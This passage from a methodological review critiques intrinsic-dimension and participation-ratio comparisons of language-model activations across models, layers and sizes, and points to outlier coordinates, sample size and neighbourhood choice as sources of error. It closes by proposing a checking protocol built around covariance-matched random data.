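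Euclidean distance may give a coordinate the wrong weight even if the model depends on it. The next part of the model normalises the activation and multiplies each coordinate by learned weights, so a coordinate with huge values can have a small effect. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate in the last layers to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In XLNet, one coordinate dominated cosine similarity, but zeroing it barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was also severe in GPT-2 but milder in BERT.

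Setting a coordinate to zero also tests how much the model depends on it, which can differ from how much it affects distances. A model may depend on a coordinate that is always 50, so zeroing it could do serious damage, but the coordinate doesn't affect a dimension estimate because it never varies. Some of the variation in outlier coordinates is informative. Macocco and colleagues found that the values of several outliers in Pythia rise or fall with the frequency of the predicted word.

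These findings favour standardising coordinates over deleting them, because standardising changes a coordinate's weight without erasing its information. Standardising does not change the model, so the damage seen when researchers disable a coordinate is not a reason to avoid standardising. But giving every coordinate the same variance is also an arbitrary choice, and it may give too little weight to a coordinate that strongly affects the output. The prediction-based distance that Zaher and colleagues discuss would weight differences by their effect on the output.

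## Comparisons across model families and reasoning tasks

Researchers often compare models using raw intrinsic-dimension estimates. Joshi and colleagues measured 28 models on multiple-choice questions and simple synthetic tasks. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compares a small and a large Llama model on four kinds of reasoning problem. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (Ma, Luo et al., 2026) includes the dimension of a model's written answers in a score for reasoning quality. None of these studies describes rescaling individual coordinates or checking for outlier dimensions.

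| | Joshi and colleagues | Anderson | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 28, from 14 million to 13 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Gemma, Llama and Mistral | Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and R1-Distill-Qwen, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters |
| Task | Ten multiple-choice datasets; two synthetic tasks for Pythia | Maths, law, science and programming | General questions from the MMLU benchmark |
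| Tokens | Last token of the prompt | Last token of the prompt | Every token of the generated answer |
| Sample size | 872 to 7,600 prompts per multiple-choice dataset | Subsamples of 164 to 7,473 prompts | One cloud per answer, of up to 15,000 tokens |
| Estimator | GRIDE with neighbours 20 and 40; also TwoNN and MLE | MLE with 10 neighbours | TLE with 20 neighbours |
| Preprocessing | None described | None described for MLE | Mean subtracted within each answer |
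| Dimension | 5 to 37 | About 20 to 25 | Often below 10 in late layers |
| Outlier check | None described | None described | None described |

TLE is a nearest-neighbour estimator that also uses the distances among a point's neighbours.

### Is the dimension really low?

Joshi and colleagues compare their intrinsic-dimension estimates of 5 to 37 with activation widths of 768 to 4,096 coordinates and conclude that the activations lie on low-dimensional surfaces. A high-variance coordinate probably doesn't fully explain these low estimates. In the invented 21-coordinate cloud, such a coordinate would need about 110 times the usual spread to lower this estimator's result to 2 with 872 points, and about 950 times with 7,600 points.

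The small samples are a bigger problem, because they give low estimates for almost any cloud. Take 1,000 points of pure noise, normally distributed with the same variance in every coordinate. The distribution of distances around a typical point implies roughly these GRIDE estimates with neighbours 20 and 40:

| Coordinates, all noise | GRIDE estimate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 24 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 300 | 62 |
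| 768 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 230 |

The fair comparison for the activation estimates of 5 to 37 is therefore with the estimates of 100 to 230 for noise of the same width, rather than with the widths of 768 to 4,096. The activation estimates are still far lower than those for noise, which supports the claim that activations have low intrinsic dimension. The exact values are much less certain, since a point cloud that fills 100 dimensions could produce an estimate of 35.

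The GRIDE log-likelihood that Joshi and colleagues print may also contain a small error, since it has $n_2-n_1+1$ where the density requires $n_2-n_1-1$. If their code has the same error, every estimate is about 15% too high, but the order of the models would not change.

Anderson makes the stronger claim that reasoning has an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 regardless of domain or model size, though the results section gives a wider range of 15 to 25. Both ranges come from activations at the last prompt token, before the model has written any reasoning, and the chat template makes this token the same in every prompt. The estimate therefore describes how the problems differ once the model has read them, and is weak evidence about the path of its reasoning.

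The difference in sample sizes also makes the similar estimates across domains weak evidence for a universal dimension. Anderson took a random subsample in each condition, drawing from 164 programming problems and 7,473 maths problems. By the same kind of calculation, 50-dimensional noise would give an MLE estimate of about 24 from 164 points and 33 from 7,473. If programming and maths had the same dimension, the full maths set should have given a clearly higher estimate.

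The values below 10 that Ma and colleagues report measure another quantity, the variation among tokens within one answer. Those tokens share a topic and most of their context, and common words recur, so an answer can occupy few dimensions even if answers to different questions vary along many more. An estimate of 8 for one of Ma's models and 20 for one of Joshi's would not by itself show that the models differ.

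*Unveiling the Reasoning Process* (2026) has the same difficulty with less data. It uses 50 maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset, at most 30 tokens from each, and 20 neighbours per token. That makes at most 1,500 points from 50 independent texts. If the estimator runs within each text, a token's 20 neighbours are over two thirds of the other tokens, which number at most 29. If it runs on all the texts pooled together, many of a token's neighbours probably come from its own text.

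### Rankings of models

A ranking of models by intrinsic dimension is less robust than the claim that their dimension is low, because a change of a few dimensions can reverse the ranking. Joshi and colleagues list estimates for 19 models on nine datasets, taken from the output of the last layer's MLP. Llama 2 13B has the second-highest estimate (26.3) on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and the second-lowest (12.6) on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of film reviews. Sample size can't explain the reversal, since the datasets have 1,000 and 1,066 prompts. A model's rank evidently depends on the dataset, so one dataset is not enough to call a model high- or low-dimensional.

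The cleanest comparisons in these data are between a base model and the version tuned to follow instructions. Width and tokeniser are the same for both, and so are the questions:

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.6 | 9.4 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 17.4 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| COPA | 22.5 | 15.4 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
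| AG News | 19.6 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 19.2 |
| MMLU science and maths | 14.8 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Compared with their untuned versions, the tuned Llama 3 has a lower intrinsic-dimension estimate on all nine datasets and the tuned Llama 2 has a higher one on all nine, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. Tuning could have changed the structure of the activations, or it could have enlarged one coordinate in Llama 3. Repeating the estimates on standardised activations would be an easy way to help distinguish these explanations, and these pairs would be a good place to start.

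Joshi and colleagues also suggest that larger models end with a lower intrinsic dimension, but their tables give little support for this. The final estimate is higher for the largest GPT-2 than for the smallest on all nine datasets, and higher for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B on six.

They also looked for a link between final dimension and accuracy. Among six Llama models, the rank correlation was −0.94 on SST2 but only −0.26 on the humanities questions in MMLU. With six models, a rank correlation must be stronger than about −0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation disappeared when they included every model that performed better than the baseline, and they describe the final dimension as a very weak guide to performance.

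Ma and colleagues report a much stronger result. Their score has a rank correlation above 0.9 with performance on every benchmark they tried. It combines three quantities:

$$\mathcal H=\log(D_{\text{world}})\cdot\frac{V}{\exp(0.1\,D_{\text{stim}})}.$$

$D_{\text{stim}}$ is the dimension of the answers, $D_{\text{world}}$ is the dimension of the token-embedding table, and $V$ is what they call information volume. Written with the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal components of an answer and the model's width $d$, the volume is

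$$V=\frac12\sum_i\log(1+d\,\lambda_i).$$

A single outlier coordinate hardly affects $V$, since multiplying one direction by 100 adds at most 4.6 to the sum. Doubling all the activations can affect it much more, adding up to 0.69 for every direction, or up to about 690 for an answer of 1,001 tokens, which can vary in 1,000 directions. The participation ratio, by contrast, does not depend on overall scale but can collapse because of one outlier coordinate.

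The formula also depends directly on width. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 coordinates and Qwen2.5-72B has 8,192, which raises the larger model's score by as much as 1.1 per direction even if the variances are identical. A longer answer can also have more directions. Larger models usually do better on benchmarks, so some of the correlation may only reflect size. The score would be more convincing if it predicted performance better than width or parameter count does.

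The hubs that Quemy found could distort the embedding term. Ma and colleagues estimate that embedding tables have nearly as many dimensions as coordinates, which is suspiciously high because MLE gives far lower values even for pure noise. TLE may be less biased, but such high estimates are still a reason to check for short rows. A drop as large as the one Quemy found for Qwen 3.8-27B would reduce $\log(D_{\text{world}})$ by a third to a half.

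Rankings by participation ratio are the most exposed to outliers. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* (2026) gives participation ratios of about 3 to 7 for eight base models. If $p_1$ is the share of variance along the leading direction, then

$$\frac{1}{PR}\;\le\;p_1\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{PR}}.$$

The leading direction accounts for 33% to 58% of the variance at a participation ratio of 3, and 14% to 38% at a ratio of 7. Differences in variance along that direction alone could produce the whole range from 3 to 7. If the direction is an outlier coordinate, the ranking gives little information about the rest of the activation. Removing the leading direction and recalculating the ratios would show how much of the ranking remains.

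### Changes across layers

Comparing the layers of one model avoids some of these problems, because the width and tokeniser stay the same. Joshi and colleagues found that the dimension of the MLP outputs rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls. They also measured accuracy at each layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activations. On the MMLU science and maths questions, the sharpest gain in accuracy always followed the peak. They reasonably describe this link as correlational.

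An outlier coordinate would have to grow or shrink at the right depth in many models to produce this rise and fall. That is possible, since massive activations appear at particular layers, but the activations measured here come from the last token, and the largest values usually occur on the first. The earlier comparison of three models also found that the average cosine could not explain the rise and fall.

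In the arithmetic tasks, the dimension starts low because every prompt ends with "A:". As with the earlier prompts that all ended in a full stop, the last-token activations start as a single point unless the model adds position information. Some increase in dimension over the early layers is therefore inevitable and doesn't show that the model has begun to form abstractions.

Ma and colleagues found that $V$ rises with depth while the dimension of the answers falls. They interpret this as later layers removing noise and strengthening relevant information. But Schulte and Rügamer found that activation lengths also grew with depth in the models they measured, and $V$ rises whenever all activations grow. Scaling each layer to the same total variance before computing $V$ would distinguish the two explanations.

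### Changes with model size

Anderson counts the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. For 5,000 US Supreme Court opinions, the count fell from 501 in the 8B model to 274 in the 70B model. He calls this change crystallisation and suggests that the larger model has compressed legal reasoning into a simpler structure. For maths, the count was 501 at both sizes, which he takes as evidence that scale does not change mathematical reasoning.

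The repeated 501 looks like a software limit. He divides this count by a similar count within each generated answer, and gives ratios of 9.82 for maths and 4.65 for science in the 8B model. These equal 501/51 and 237/51, which fits an analysis that kept at most 500 components for the whole cloud and 50 for each answer, then returned one more than the limit if those components didn't reach 95%. He doesn't mention such limits, so this is an inference. If it is right, 501 means "more than 500", and the maths counts for the two models could be very different.

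The same inference undermines a second finding about law, that the ratio fell tenfold, from 9.82 to 0.98. The count for the whole cloud fell by less than half, so the count within each answer must have risen from 51 to about 280, as it would if the second analysis had no limit of 50. Elsewhere in the paper, Anderson gives the 8B ratio as about 1.1, which would mean the ratio hardly changed.

The fall from more than 500 components to 274 may still be real, but one outlier direction could produce it. If the variances decline exponentially from one component to the next, a new direction that holds 74% of the total variance would reduce the count by 45%, the size of the reported drop, even if the other directions did not change. Removing the leading component from both models and counting again would test this explanation.

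The differences between domains are harder to defend because the sample sizes also differed. Programming needed 92 to 115 components for 164 problems, science about 236 for 500, and maths at least 500 for 7,473. A sample of 164 points can never need more than 163 components, so programming had to come out lower than the other two.

Another measure in the paper shows why a comparison with random data is useful. It compares the directions in which different answers move from their first activation to their last, and the similarity was 0.94 for law in the larger model. But the first activation always belongs to the same token of the chat template, and the last often belongs to a token that ends the answer. If these two kinds of token have different average activations, every answer moves in a similar direction, whatever it is about. If this shared movement is three times as long as the part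 that varies between answers, the similarity is 0.95.

The second measure is the cosine between successive steps, which was about −0.4 in all domains and both models. Anderson interprets this as a universal oscillation in transformer reasoning. Completely independent points give −0.5, because each point is the end of one step and the start of the next. If neighbouring activations have correlation $\rho$, and the correlation declines geometrically with distance, the expected value is about

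$$-\frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

A correlation of 0.2 gives exactly −0.4, so the measured value is close to what a nearly random sequence would give. It can be explained without opposing forces inside the model.

### Differences that no rescaling removes

Standardising can correct differences in coordinate scale between models' activations, but not other differences. Of these, width is probably the least serious for nearest-neighbour estimates. Adding coordinates that are constant across points doesn't change the distances between them, so extra width changes the estimate only if the added coordinates vary.

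The tokeniser affects which points are in the point cloud. Among the models that Joshi and colleagues used, vocabularies range from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 256,000 in Gemma. The last token may be a whole long word in one model but only the end of that word in another. A limit of 30 tokens also covers less text for a model with a smaller vocabulary.

A difference in sample size can be mistaken for an effect of the task. Joshi and colleagues contrast a sharp peak on COPA with a flatter curve on the MMLU science and maths questions, and connect this to the difference between reasoning and recalling facts. But the MMLU set has three times as many prompts, so the 40 nearest neighbours make up 1.3% of its points, compared with 4% for COPA, and the two estimates apply to different scales.

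A similar problem may affect an experiment in which Ma and colleagues added question types one at a time, up to 13. The estimated dimension rose with each addition, though more slowly in models with higher-dimensional embedding tables, and they attribute the rise to conceptual diversity. Their method section describes a separate estimate for each answer, but there is no reason to expect the average of these estimates to keep rising. If they instead pooled the answers, the number of points grew along with the variety of questions. More points alone can raise an estimate, as Capelli found with a molecule whose true dimension never changed. Keeping the total number of points fixed while adding question types would remove this effect.

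Tokens from one answer are not independent samples, so an answer of 1,000 tokens may contain much less information about the shape of the activation cloud than 1,000 separate prompts do. Ma and colleagues shuffled the order of the activations to test for sequence effects and report that the compact structure did not reappear. But TLE and $V$ depend only on the set of points, so shuffling the stored activations can't change either. A useful check would exclude neighbours that are close in the text, as researchers do when they estimate dimension from other time series.

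Finally, the neighbourhood size can differ between models. Joshi and colleagues used neighbours 20 and 40 for every model. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* chose the GRIDE scale separately for each model, looking for a range where the estimate is stable. This is sensible for describing one model well, but it makes rankings harder to trust. Suppose two models have identical curves, with estimates of 30 at the closest neighbours, 22 at intermediate ones and 15 at distant ones. Slight noise could lead a researcher to choose the intermediate scale for one and the distant scale for the other, and report a difference of 7 dimensions.

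A fixed choice of neighbours 20 and 40 may fall within a stable range for one model and outside it for another. Publishing the whole curve of dimension estimates across neighbourhood sizes avoids this choice and can also help reveal a high-variance coordinate.

### A proposed protocol

The following procedure is a proposal. It combines checks that other researchers have used separately with a control made from random data.

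1. **Use the same texts and the same number of points.** Take one token per text, at the same place in the text, and remove exact duplicates. This prevents differences in sample size and correlated tokens from looking like differences between models. It can't make two tokenisers equivalent, but ending every text with the same short phrase reduces the problem.

2. **Look for unusual points.** List any tokens with massive activations, and count how often each point is among the two nearest neighbours of another. If a few points are responsible for a large share of the distance ratios, report the estimate with and without them. This tests for hubs, which no change to the coordinates would reveal.

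3. **Estimate the dimension in four versions of the cloud.** Use the raw activations, then centred, standardised and outlier-removed versions. Choose the rule for removing coordinates in advance and apply it to every model. The raw and centred results must be identical for Euclidean nearest-neighbour estimates, so any difference reveals a mistake in the code. The other two versions test whether a few coordinates determine the result, although standardising can also enlarge noise.

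4. **Cover a range of neighbours.** For GRIDE, this could run from the first and second to the 32nd and 64th. A ranking that holds over the whole range doesn't depend on one researcher's choice of scale.

5. **Repeat on random subsamples.** Draw them without replacement, because drawing the same point twice creates a distance of zero. The spread of the results shows how large a gap must be before it means anything.

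6. **Compare each cloud with random data that have the same covariance and sample size.** This shows how much of the estimate follows from the variances and correlations alone.

The random data are easy to make. Let $X$ be the centred table of activations, with one row per text. Multiply it by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, chosen so that it leaves a column of ones unchanged. Each row of the new table $Y=QX$ is a random mixture of all the original activations. With many rows and no extreme points, such mixtures are close to normally distributed. The covariance is exactly the same, because

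$$Y^{\top}Y=X^{\top}Q^{\top}QX=X^{\top}X.$$

The mixing destroys clusters and curved surfaces but keeps the width, the sample size and every high-variance direction. It works even when there are fewer texts than coordinates. Drawing new points from a fitted normal distribution is simpler, but the new points' sample covariance would differ slightly from the original.

This control is useful only for nearest-neighbour estimates, since the participation ratio and effective rank are the same for $X$ and $Y$ by construction. It also requires removing massive activations first. Otherwise, a value of 1,000 on one token in 100 would become a coordinate that varies widely on every row, which would distort neighbour distances in the control but not in the original data.

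Take again the two models with estimates of 12 and 25, and suppose that the full set of results at one scale is as follows:

| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 12 | 25 |
| Centred | 12 | 25 |
| Standardised | 24 | 26 |
| Outlier coordinates removed | 23 | 25 |
| Random data with model A's or B's covariance | 14 | 29 |

The random data reproduce nearly the whole gap, so the gap comes from how the variance is spread and not from curved structure or clusters. Removing or rescaling the outlier coordinates almost eliminates it. If the estimates vary by 2 dimensions across subsamples, a researcher should not rank these models. If the random data had instead given an estimate of 40 for both models, the covariance could not explain the gap, and the next step would be to look for clusters or near-duplicate activations.

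A sensible rule is to accept a ranking only if the order is the same in the raw, standardised and outlier-removed versions, at every scale chosen in advance, and the gap is larger than the variation between subsamples. If the random data show the same gap, the ranking can be kept, but only as a claim about the spread of variance. This rule will reject some real differences, for example where standardising enlarges noise in only one of the models, so a rejected ranking doesn't show that two models have the same dimension.
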